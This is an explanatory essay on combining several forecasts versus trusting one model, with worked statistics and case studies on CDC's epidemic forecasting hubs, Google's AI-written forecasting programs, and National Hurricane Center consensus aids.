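# Several independent AI forecasters or one trusted model for public decisions

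## Why averaging several forecasts can help, and when it does not

Forecast combination means merging several forecasts of the same quantity or event into one, usually by taking their mean or median. The idea goes back at least to 1906, when the English scientist Francis Galton noticed that the average of 787 guesses in an ox-weighing competition was very close to the true weight. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, recounts this example and reports that almost 14 percent of the forecasting papers published in 2021 dealt with combining forecasts.

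A weather service has to predict where a storm will land, and a health ministry how many hospital beds it will need next month. Both can usually consult more than one forecaster, meaning any system, human or machine, that states a probability or a predicted quantity that someone can later score. The institution can treat one system's output as the official answer (a single authoritative model) or combine several forecasts into an ensemble. A single model is easier to explain, and when it fails, it is clear whose model it was. An ensemble protects against the failure of any one member and often has smaller errors, though not always. Whether it does depends largely on how the members' errors relate to one another.

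### Four meanings of "independent"

People who defend a pool of models tend to say that the models are independent, which can mean at least four things. The models may come from different builders, such as separate companies or universities, run on separate code, or learn from separate data. Or their errors may be uncorrelated, so that knowing the size and direction of one model's error doesn't help predict another's.

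Averaging works only when the forecasters' errors are uncorrelated. Separate builders, code and data may lead to uncorrelated errors but do not guarantee them. Two teams can write their programs separately, fit both to the same surveillance records, and miss the same turning point. Statisticians measure this with the error correlation, which runs from 1 (the errors rise and fall together) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (one model overshoots whenever the other undershoots). An institution can estimate it only from forecasts it has already scored. Ideally, the forecasts in a pool would fall on opposite sides of the true value, but Wang and colleagues note that this is rare because the forecasters usually learn from overlapping information and use similar methods.

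### What averaging subtracts

The usual measure of error for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty, because if the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q.

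Because the Brier score is a squared error, a simple piece of algebra applies to it. Call the members' forecasts f₁ to f_N, their mean f̄, and the outcome y. Each member's squared error splits into three parts:

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)²

Now average over the members. Their distances from their own mean sum to zero, so the middle part vanishes. Rearranging gives

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

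The squared error of an averaged forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus a diversity term, which is the members' average squared distance from their mean. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this identity in 1994. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 for an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The mean forecast is 0.75, with a squared error of 0.0625. Each forecast is 0.15 from the mean, so the diversity term is 0.0225, which is the difference between 0.085 and 0.0625.

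The diversity term can never be negative, so the ensemble always does at least as well as its members do on average. It can still do much worse than its best member, as it does here, scoring 0.0625 against 0.01. On a single yes-or-no question, the ensemble can never beat its best member, because every probability lies on the same side of the outcome. Over many questions it can, if different members are more accurate on different questions. If the two forecasters swap forecasts on a second event that also happens, each averages 0.085 over the pair, and the ensemble beats both with 0.0625.

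An institution that seeks as much disagreement as it can get can end up with a worse forecast. If the forecast of 0.9 is replaced with one of 0.1, the diversity term almost triples, to 0.0625, but the average member's error rises to 0.485 and the ensemble's to 0.4225. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that diversity has to be traded off against the members' accuracy, and that much of the literature is wrong to try to maximise it. The paper also criticises researchers for often citing the identity as the reason all ensembles work, when in this form it holds only for squared error and a plain mean. It proves similar results for several other error measures, but simple counts of right and wrong answers behave differently. If three classifiers are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority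 vote is right about 65 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 35 percent.

### How many models a pool is worth

The identity describes forecasts after the outcome is in. To judge a pool beforehand one needs its expected error, and here the correlation enters. Suppose N models are equally good and unbiased (they overshoot as much as they undershoot), each has error variance s², and every pair has error correlation r. The variance of their mean adds up N terms of s² and N(N − 1) terms of rs², and divides the total by N². That comes to

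s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

Adding models shrinks the term that contains N but leaves rs² unchanged. If the errors were uncorrelated, the variance would be s²/N. The effective number of models is the number of uncorrelated models that would do as well as the N correlated ones, and it equals N/(1 + (N − 1)r). It cannot exceed 1/r, however many models are added.

| Error correlation | 2 models | 5 models | 28 models | Limit |
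|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 28 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Twenty-eight models with a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. This is an illustration, but the figures are realistic. An American ensemble for COVID-19 deaths combined 28 models, and Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average correlation of about 0.60 among models of COVID-19 cases. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already worked out upper bounds on how many independent sources a set of dependent ones is worth, and called those bounds "remarkably low".

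The best model to add next is therefore often not the most accurate one left. If each of the 28 models at r = 0.6 has a variance of 1, their mean has a variance of 0.614. Adding a twenty-ninth model of the same kind leaves it at 0.61. Adding an equally accurate model with uncorrelated errors instead lowers it to 0.574 with equal weights, and to 0.40 if the new model gets half the weight. This supports Dudley and Eisenberg's proposal to average similar models within their own group before combining the groups. For language models, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the third most accurate member added the most to the best pool.

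Averaging does not remove a bias that all the models share. If every model's forecasts are half a degree too warm on average, their mean is too, however many models there are. If all members have the same bias b, the expected squared error of the mean is b² plus the variance above, and changing N or r does not reduce the b² term. The usual correlation coefficient does not detect this bias either, because it measures how errors vary together around their own averages. A pool can therefore have a low error correlation even when all its models are biased in the same direction.

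A high correlation between forecasters' errors does not always mean that they made the same mistake, because events nobody could have foreseen affect everyone's error. In *Combining Forecasts*, Elliott and Liao (2025) tried to separate shared mistakes from unforeseeable events in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly panel of economists. They estimated the foreseeable part of economic growth with a simple statistical model and measured each forecaster's distance from that estimate instead of from the outcome. The correlations were somewhat lower, but all were still positive and most were high. Similar information seems to lead to similar errors, even among people who work for different firms.

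### One model run many times, or several models

Meteorologists build ensembles in two ways. A single-model ensemble runs one model many times, each time with slightly different starting conditions or random draws. It gives a fair picture of how much the forecast depends on imperfect measurements of today's weather. But every run uses the same equations, so adding runs does not reduce the model's own errors. A multi-model ensemble combines different models, usually from different builders, so some of those errors may cancel.

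Seasonal forecasting, which looks months ahead, provided an early test. Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer (2005), in *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting*, compared multi-model and single-model ensembles using DEMETER, a collection of forecasts that several models made retrospectively for past seasons. The multi-model ensemble scored better on both single-value and probability forecasts. Part of the reason is that runs of one model tend to cluster too tightly, and adding other models spreads the forecast out to something nearer the real uncertainty (Stockdale, Doblas-Reyes and Ferranti, 2009, *EUROSIP*). Pulling a single model's forecast toward the long-run average for the season can also widen it and make its probabilities more reliable, but this weakens any signal in the forecast.

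### When the better model wins

*The Combination of Forecasts*, a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, started the modern literature on combining forecasts, and it covers the case where one forecast is better than the other. Bates and Granger observed that statisticians and businessmen with two forecasts usually try to find the better one and discard the other. They thought this unwise because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some independent information. It may be based on data that the other forecaster ignored, or it may assume a different relationship between the same variables. They added that if the forecasts differ only in that assumption, combining them does not necessarily improve on the better one.

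Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, sets out their formula. If model A has a typical error of σ_A and model B one of σ_B, and B gets weight w, the variance of the combined error is

(1 − w)²σ_A² + w²σ_B² + 2w(1 − w)rσ_Aσ_B

If A's typical error is 1 and B's is 1.5, A alone has an error variance of 1. An equal average of the two has a variance of 0.96 if the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.2, which is slightly better than A alone, and 1.26 if r is 0.6, which is clearly worse. The average is better than A only when r is below 0.25. If B's typical error were more than about 1.73 times A's, the equal average would be worse than A alone even with uncorrelated errors.

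Unequal weights do better. Bates and Granger derived the weight that minimises the variance, and also suggested a cruder rule, which ignores the correlation and weights each model by the inverse of its past squared error. For the same two models:

| Error correlation | A alone | Equal average | Weights from past accuracy | Best possible weights | Best weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
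| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.27 | 0.78 | −0.64 |

At r = 0.6, the best combination gives B almost no weight. In the bottom row, B's weight is negative (−0.64). When the two models tend to err in the same direction and B errs by more, B's forecast shows roughly which way A has gone wrong, so the ideal combination subtracts some of B. Few institutions would trust a negative weight like this, and they would be right to hesitate, because it depends on knowing the correlation very precisely.

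Bates and Granger's own example gives mixed evidence for combining forecasts. They forecast the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water sector from 1950 to 1965 with a straight-line trend and an exponential one. In the recalculation that Clements reports, the squared errors sum to 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential. A combination with a weight of 0.16 on the straight line lowers the total to 78.8. A plain average gives about 110, calculated from the yearly errors, which is better than the mean of the two separate totals, 174, but worse than the exponential alone. The weighted combination improved on the exponential because the exponential ran too high and the straight line too low, so their biases partly cancelled. Correcting the exponential forecasts for their own past bias reduces their total to 77.0, slightly better than the combination. The 0.16 weight was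 also calculated from the full record of errors, which was not available in 1950.

Averaging also gives too little weight to facts that only one forecaster knows, a weakness Granger himself described in 1989. For example, two forecasters might share a baseline estimate that a river will crest at 3 metres. One also knows that heavy rain upstream will add a metre, and the other knows that melting snow will add a metre. Each forecasts 4 metres, so the average is 4, but their combined information implies 5. The weight given to each private fact shrinks further as more forecasters are added. Granger's remedy also uses the baseline forecast. In this example, doubling the average and subtracting the baseline gives 5 metres. The more direct remedy is for the forecasters to share their facts before they forecast, although that also makes their remaining errors more alike.

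### Why plain averages often beat fitted weights

For decades, researchers have tried to improve on the plain average of several forecasts by estimating weights from past errors, but the plain average has kept outperforming the weighted ones. This is puzzling because the best weights are never worse than equal ones, so an institution with a record of past errors should be able to estimate weights that improve on the plain average. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces reports of it back to the early 1980s.

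The standard explanation is that estimated weights contain errors. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported it with simulations, and Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, supplied the theory. In the simplest case, where the error in the weight is unrelated to the forecasts, estimating the weight increases the expected squared error by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Using equal weights increases it by the squared distance between one half and the ideal weight, times the same variance of the difference. Fitted weights therefore do worse than equal weights when the estimate is typically further from the ideal weight than one half is.

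The number of past cases needed before fitted weights beat a simple average depends on the models. Elliott and Liao estimate that fitting weights to m forecasters over T past cases raises the error variance by about (m − 1)/T of its value under ideal weights. For two models with typical errors of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.2, about six past cases would be enough. With errors of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.6, which is closer to real pools, it takes about 70. For a quarterly forecast that is more than seventeen years, and the models and the economy would have to stay the same throughout.

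In an earlier version of this work, *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, Elliott (2011) examined 1,229 pairs of professional forecasters and found only one pair with negatively correlated errors. Most pairs also had similar accuracy, perhaps because poor forecasters drop out. The ideal weights are then close to equal, so fitted weights can improve little on the plain average. Elliott and Liao tested this on 6,648 groups of three forecasters with more than 40 quarters in common. Fitted weights beat the plain average every time on the data used to fit them, as they must. On new data, the plain average won in about half the groups, and it requires no record of past forecasts.

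*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes the estimation-error explanation. It argues that, in the usual statistical comparison, errors in the weights hardly matter, and that the variability of the underlying models is far larger than any difference the weights make. The dispute is unsettled, but both accounts suggest that an institution will gain more from choosing the members well than from tuning their weights. Tuning is harder still when the weights are unstable, and *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) points out that the shifting conditions that make people want to combine forecasts also make the weights unstable.

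Smith and Wallis support the crude compromise of weighting forecasts by past accuracy and ignoring the correlations between their errors. This advice applies only to setting the weights, where a badly estimated correlation does harm. The correlations still determine how much averaging can improve accuracy.

### Choosing the best model in advance

Using the single best model instead of an average works well if one knows which model is best. *To combine or not to combine*, by Michèle Hibon and Theodoros Evgeniou, tested this on the 3,003 data series of the M3-competition, a public contest among forecasting methods. On average, the best individual forecasts did as well as the best combinations, but identifying the best ones required knowing the outcomes. When a rule that used only earlier data made the choice, the selected combinations were significantly more accurate than the selected single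 methods, and less variable. The paper concludes that the advantage of combining is that it is less risky than selecting one method. *Forecast Combinations* (Timmermann, 2006) reports that across many studies, combinations likewise beat the model that had looked best beforehand.

If the two models with errors of 1 and 1.5 have an error correlation of 0.6, their equal average has a mean squared error of 1.26, compared with 1 for the better model and 2.25 for the worse one. An institution that relies on a single model therefore needs a more than 79 percent chance of picking the better one to expect a lower squared error than the average gives.

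## Epidemic forecasts: pooled teams and a rival written by AI

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an open flu forecasting challenge called FluSight since the 2013–14 season. In April 2020 it set up a similar project for COVID-19, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A third hub covers respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common infection that is most dangerous to infants and old people. CDC's own forecasting centre (CFA) now coordinates the COVID-19 hub and builds its combined forecasts, according to CDC's *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season*. The hubs archive every team's forecasts, so anyone can check afterwards whether CDC would have done better to rely on a single team.

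### How the hubs combine forecasts

Each team submits forecasts once a week in a fixed format. It gives 23 quantiles of the number of deaths or hospital admissions for each state it covers and each of the next few weeks. A quantile is a value that the true number should fall below with a stated probability. The 0.5 quantile is the team's middle estimate, and the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles are the ends of a range that should contain the true number 95 percent of the time.

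The hub builds the ensemble by taking the median of all the teams' values for each of the 23 quantiles, counting every team equally. The COVID-19 hub used the mean for its first seven weeks and changed to the median in July 2020. Extreme forecasts affect the median less. If five teams predict 100, 110, 120, 130 and 900 deaths, the mean is 272 but the median is 120. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022), the main evaluation of the COVID-19 hub, also tested more complex ways of combining the forecasts. These were modestly more accurate, but their performance varied more. Economists have found much the same with fitted weights.

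CDC publishes the flu ensemble on its website and lists the contributing teams. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) used 37 forecasts from 29 groups and predicted between 4,100 and 24,000 admissions nationally for the week ending February 28. CDC warns on the page that the ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes, and that its accuracy had already dropped during such changes that season. CDC is therefore responsible for the official forecast, and each team's forecast stays in a public archive under the team's name.

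### How the hubs score forecasts

The Brier score works for yes-or-no events, but the hubs forecast numbers as ranges, so they use the weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better. It builds on a simpler score for a single range, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range, multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability the forecaster gave to a miss. Cramer and colleagues give the example of a 50 percent range from 40 to 60 when the true number is 30. The width is 20, the range missed by 10, and 2/0.5 is 4, so the score is 20 + 40 = 60. If the forecaster had called it a 95 percent range, the penalty would have been 400 instead of 40.

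The 23 quantiles form 11 such ranges and a median. To get the WIS, one multiplies each range's score by α/2, adds these products to half the median's absolute error, and divides the total by 11.5. The WIS is in the same units as the forecast, such as deaths per week. If a forecast has no spread, its WIS equals its absolute error.

Suppose a forecaster gives only a median of 50 and a 50 percent range from 40 to 60. With one range, the divisor is 1.5. If the outcome is 30, the WIS is (10 + 15)/1.5, or 16.7. A narrower range of 45 to 55 would score 18.3, and a wider one of 25 to 75 would score 15. If the outcome is 50, the narrower range would score 1.7 and the wider one 8.3. Lower scores are better, so a narrow range helps only if the outcome falls in or near it.

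Errors are larger in large states and bad weeks, so evaluators usually report a relative score. They divide a model's score by that of a baseline that repeats last week's number, and adjust for how difficult the forecasts were. A relative score of 1 means the model was no better than the baseline.

### The ensemble against the best single model

Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. They compared 28 models, including the hub's own ensemble and baseline. The median model's absolute error was 0.87 times the baseline's, compared with 0.67 for the best single model, from a team at the University of Massachusetts, and 0.66 for the ensemble. The gap was slightly wider on the weighted interval score, where the best single model scored 0.63 and the ensemble 0.61. The hub received death forecasts from an average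 of 41 models a week during 2021, and pooling that many models produced a forecast barely better than that of the best single model.

The best single model is a hard standard, though, because nobody knew in April 2020 which one it would be. A comparison with the median model is closer to the choice that CDC faced, and the ensemble's error was 24 percent lower than that model's. The ensemble was also steadier. It was less likely than any other model to make the best forecast for a given state and week, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time and the only one to beat the baseline in every state and territory. Its 95 percent ranges contained the true number 90 percent of the time, while those of three other models did so less than 35 percent of the time.

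The flu ensemble has trailed the best single models by more. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, ranked it second of 23 models in the first season and fifth of 18 in the second. These are the relative WIS values of the ensemble and some of the models that took part in both seasons:

| Model | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
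|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| PSI-DICE | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| UMass-trends_ensemble | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| GT-FluFNP | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| CU-ensemble | 1.08 | 0.83 |

MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, from Northeastern University, went from slightly worse than the baseline to first place. The case for picking a single model rests on CMU-TimeSeries, from Carnegie Mellon University, the only model to beat the ensemble in both seasons. CDC's flu forecasts would have improved if it had replaced the ensemble in 2022 with CMU-TimeSeries, the previous season's winner. But an entry of the same name had ranked eleventh in the evaluation of COVID-19 death forecasts, so a model's record on one disease was a poor guide to its performance on another.

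Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, reviewed ten seasons between 2014 and 2025 and found the FluSight ensemble among the top forecasts in every one. No type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than other types when the challenge was to forecast doctor visits for flu-like illness, but they lost this advantage after the target changed to hospital admissions.

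The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched RespiCast in 2023, a hub that forecasts flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) reports that over the hub's first two winters, the ensemble beat the individual models in most countries and most rounds. Its forecast ranges were somewhat too narrow. It performed less well in some weeks, and the evaluation suggests that the reasons included fewer participating teams, noisy data, late reports and the course of the epidemics.

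### Errors at turning points

The ensembles do worst when an epidemic changes direction. During the COVID-19 waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, so the ensemble did too. Its worst four-week forecasts came from early December 2020, during the winter surge, when 15 of the 26 models were more accurate that week.

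Flu admissions rose early and fast in the autumn of 2022. In one week of late November, the FluSight ensemble's one-week-ahead 95 percent ranges contained the true number in only 29 percent of states and territories. For four-week-ahead forecasts, the lowest figure of the season was 15 percent. According to Mathis and colleagues, only one model's 95 percent ranges contained the true number more than 80 percent of the time between October and January. Its name, LUCompUncertLab-humanjudgment, suggests that it relied on people's judgement. It had too few forecasts to qualify for the full evaluation, so its result may have been luck.

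These are also the weeks when a hospital most needs a forecast. Averaging helps little, because most of the models miss in the same direction. Giving more weight to the models that do well at turning points is difficult because, as Mathis and colleagues note, it has been hard to identify either the turning points or those models in advance. Cramer and colleagues warn that judging models only on past surges could reward a model that keeps predicting dramatic changes, including ones that never happen.

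### How much the shared errors cost

Dudley and Eisenberg found the average error correlation of about 0.60 in one-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 cases made between July 2020 and December 2022. They also sorted the models into groups with similar errors. With three groups, the average correlation inside a group was 0.82, and with four it was 0.91. Sorting by similarity always raises such figures, but at 0.91 the members of a group are nearly interchangeable. Loosening the entry criteria made little difference. With 58 models in 20 groups, the first group still held 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86.

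The models shared much of their data. Of the 28 that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, 24 used reported case counts, while only nine used data on people's movements. Seven assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Using more kinds of data did not guarantee better forecasts. Three of the seven best single models used nothing beyond counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

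To show how much shared errors hurt an ensemble, Dudley and Eisenberg imagine 28 weak models, each with an absolute error 0.95 times the baseline's. They argue that if the errors were unbiased and uncorrelated, the ensemble's error would be 0.95/28, or about 0.03. This figure is too low because averaging divides the variance by 28, as they say, but divides the absolute error only by the square root of 28, about 5.3. The ensemble's error would be about 0.18, which is 82 percent better than the baseline instead of 97 percent.

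The corrected calculation fits the real hub quite well. For 28 models with a correlation of 0.6, the earlier variance formula gives 0.614, so averaging multiplies the typical error by the square root of 0.614, or 0.78. The median model scored 0.87, so the predicted ensemble score is 0.87 × 0.78, or 0.68. The actual ensemble scored 0.66, which is what the calculation gives with a correlation of 0.56.

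Some of this closeness must be luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the scores from forecasts of deaths. The real models also didn't fit the formula's assumptions. They varied widely in skill, shared a bias at turning points, and were combined by taking their median for most of the period. Still, the calculation is a rough guide to which improvements would matter. Doubling the number of models to 56 would leave the predicted error at 0.68, while halving the correlation to 0.3 would lower it to 0.50.

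Dudley and Eisenberg therefore want the hubs to reward models for improving the ensemble. A hub could publish each model's contribution, along with a table of error correlations, so that teams could see which approaches were already common. Teams could also train a model to avoid the ensemble's errors, even if this made the model itself somewhat less accurate, as long as it still beat the baseline.

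### Google's AI-written forecasting models

In 2025 Google entered this field with forecasting software written by a large language model. Its system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), has the model write programs for any task that a computer can score. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published in 2026, describes how ERA works. The language model receives a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, and writes a program. The system runs and scores the program, then picks one of the programs written so far and has the model rewrite it. It tends to pick programs that rank high, but it adds a bonus for those it has seldom built on, so it can go back to an earlier idea when the current one stops improving. Each COVID-19 search went through 2,000 programs.

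Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, after most of the season had passed. For each forecasting period, ERA searched for the program that did best over the preceding six weeks and used it to forecast the weeks that followed. The programs used only past admissions and the population of each state. Their average WIS over the season was 25.9, 11 percent better than the hub ensemble's 29.1. On the same score, the COVID-19 deaths ensemble had beaten its best single model by about 3 percent.

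### Data that forecasters did not have at the time

Hospitals often report late, and health agencies then correct their figures. CDC's flu page of February 2026 showed that in 28 states and territories, including California, Texas and New York, fewer than 80 percent of hospitals had reported for the latest week. Suppose the first figure for last week is 60 admissions, corrected a month later to 100. A team forecasting live has to start from 60. A researcher who tests the same model the following spring on the corrected records starts from 100 and will probably do better, a problem forecasters call information leakage.

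Aygün and colleagues used the data as they stood on May 1, 2025 for the entire season, and noted that this ignored any differences from what forecasters had at the time. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained the forecasts and checked how much this mattered. They sorted them by how much the latest available figure later changed:

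| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS divided by the hub ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Google's programs and the hub ensemble did equally well where the figures hardly changed, but Google's were 31 percent better where the figures changed most. Forecasts dated December 28, 2024, when holiday reporting was unreliable, accounted for 28 percent of Google's total advantage. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20 percent of it, and in all nine the live figures had misled the hub ensemble.

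Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain. The table supports this but does not quite prove it, because the relation is uneven in the middle rows and a better model may also have more to gain in weeks with large corrections. Rerunning ERA on the figures available each week would be a cleaner test. Without the gain from leakage, ERA ties with the hub ensemble, which Bracher and Funk still call impressive. They add that many studies testing new methods against the hubs' archives have the same flaw, and they recommend entering the live competition instead.

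Even in live forecasting, some forecasts come in late. In the evaluation by Cramer and colleagues, teams sent or changed about 6 percent of submissions more than a day after the deadline. These teams had to declare that they were fixing errors in their code and had used only data from before the deadline.

### The live 2025–26 season

Google began sending live flu forecasts to CDC in November 2025 and joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs late that year. In the earlier study, ERA had selected one program for each period, but the live version combined many of its programs into an ensemble. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that the live version matched or beat the hub ensembles for all three diseases. Leakage cannot explain the result, because Google submitted the forecasts before anyone knew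 the outcomes.

Google Research (2026) reported in April that its entry was at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. RSV has no public leaderboard, but Google found similar results in an internal analysis. Nicholas Reich, the University of Massachusetts biostatistician who runs the two leaderboards, is also a consultant on Google's project and a co-author of the paper by Martinson and colleagues. His dual role matters less than it might elsewhere because the hubs archive the forecasts, so others can rescore them. Google's published ranking uses the logarithm of the number of admissions, so forecasting twice the true number is penalized about as much in Wyoming as in California, whereas large states dominate the ordinary WIS.

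One season is a short record, and Bracher and Funk point out that relative performance can change a lot over time. Still, a single company's system kept up with the pooled forecasts of dozens of expert groups on three diseases at once.

The two competing ensembles, one from many groups and one from a single system, overlap because Google's entry is part of the FluSight ensemble. It was one of the 37 forecasts that CDC combined in February, and CDC (2026) still listed it as a contributor at the end of May. One entry can shift a median of 37 only slightly, so the overlap barely affects the comparison. For the same reason, CDC's official forecast gains little from Google's accuracy as long as every entry has the same weight.

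### How different the AI-written models are

Martinson and colleagues describe the AI-written models as methodologically diverse. In the earlier study, Aygün and colleagues compared the code of ERA's programs by using a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, and found that different methods formed separate clusters. This shows only that the code differs. There is still reason to expect shared errors, because the COVID-19 programs of 2024–25 were all trained on the same admissions data, the same language model wrote them, and ERA selected them by the same score.

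Without outside guidance, ERA also tends to settle on a few techniques. Aygün and colleagues ran 92 searches on a general forecasting benchmark, one per dataset, and the results converged strongly on a few kinds of model, mainly gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. On a biology task, two of the three searches without advice used an existing method, ComBat, as did a search instructed to use a different method. The system of Martinson and colleagues includes an automated judge that checks whether a program follows the scientific theory in its instructions, which should limit this drift.

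Google could also vary which language model writes the programs. Aygün and colleagues ran ERA on a flu forecasting task with models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and it worked with all of them. This does not show whether programs written by different models would make different errors.

Much of the variety in the COVID-19 study came from the human teams. Aygün and colleagues took the short public descriptions of eight models that teams had submitted to the hub, one of them only three sentences long, and had ERA write its own version of each model. The language model then compared the eight in pairs, and ERA wrote hybrids meant to combine the best of both. Of the 26 hybrids, 11 beat both of the models they combined. The most successful ones joined different approaches, such as a model of how the disease spreads and a statistical model of recent trends.

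In a test on three weeks of April 2025, 14 of ERA's strategies beat the hub ensemble. Eleven of them came from competing teams' methods, ten as hybrids and one as a direct copy. The other three started from ideas proposed by two of Google's AI research tools. This test also used corrected data, so the win over the hub ensemble is as doubtful as the 11 percent figure. The comparison among ERA's own strategies is more reliable because they all had the same data. The live system is a later version and may depend less on the teams' methods.

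### If the human teams stopped

ERA could keep combining the methods that teams have already described, but new methods and the outside data that some teams use would be harder to replace. ERA's versions beat the original submissions in six of the eight cases, with the help of corrected data. In the two cases where they did worse, the original teams had used outside data that ERA lacked. Judging by the autumn of 2022, entries that rely on something other than the recent admissions curve may matter most at a turning point.

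Teams that disband may also lose experience. Hines and colleagues found that teams tended to be more accurate the more years they had taken part in FluSight, although the link was statistically significant in only four seasons and may simply reflect weaker teams dropping out. A team that disbanded for a few years would probably be less accurate when it returned.

CDC would also have less to check the remaining forecaster against. When 29 groups forecast the same number, CDC can see when one is far from the others and ask why. If it relied on Google alone, CDC would still be responsible for the official forecast, but Google would decide when to change the system and whether to keep running it.

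However, the human teams require a lot of expert time. Martinson and colleagues argue that hand-built models are hard to extend to smaller areas or new diseases, and their system performed well on RSV, for which there was little past data. Many counties will never have 29 groups forecasting their hospital admissions, so without an AI-written forecast they may have none.

For the national and state forecasts, CDC can average Google's entry with an ensemble of all the others instead of choosing between them. If the two are equally accurate, averaging them lowers the typical error by about 2.5 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and by about 11 percent when the correlation is 0.6. The 2025–26 flu forecasts needed to calculate the actual correlation are already in CDC's archive.

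## Hurricane forecasting: one AI model against the consensus

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues the official forecast for every tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Every six hours it publishes the expected position of the storm's centre and the storm's maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. For years the most accurate track forecasts came from averaging several models. In 2025 a single AI model from Google DeepMind beat those averages at most lead times, and it often beat the official forecast.

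### How many models become one official forecast

Forecasters have three hours from the start of a forecast cycle to release the forecast. Large physics-based models, which solve the equations of motion for the atmosphere, usually take longer. The US Global Forecast System (GFS), for example, finishes about an hour after the official forecast goes out. NHC therefore takes each model's previous run, usually six hours old, and shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength. Forecasters compare these adjusted runs with statistical models and averages of models, then write one forecast under NHC's name.

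NHC calls the averages consensus aids. TVCA, a simple consensus for Atlantic tracks, averages whichever of its member models are available, as long as there are at least two. HCCA, a corrected consensus, weights its members by past performance and tries to remove their biases. If a model has been placing storms 20 miles too far east, HCCA moves that model's forecast west before averaging. The correction can make the forecast worse when developers change a model between seasons, because its past errors no longer match its current ones.

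*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), NHC's yearly check on its own accuracy, compared these aids over the 2023 to 2025 seasons. HCCA, TVCA and a second corrected aid from Florida State University were the best guides to Atlantic tracks, and the official forecast had about the same skill. TVCA was slightly ahead at the longer lead times, so the corrections did not clearly improve the forecasts. In 2025 alone, HCCA beat the other consensus aids at every lead time.

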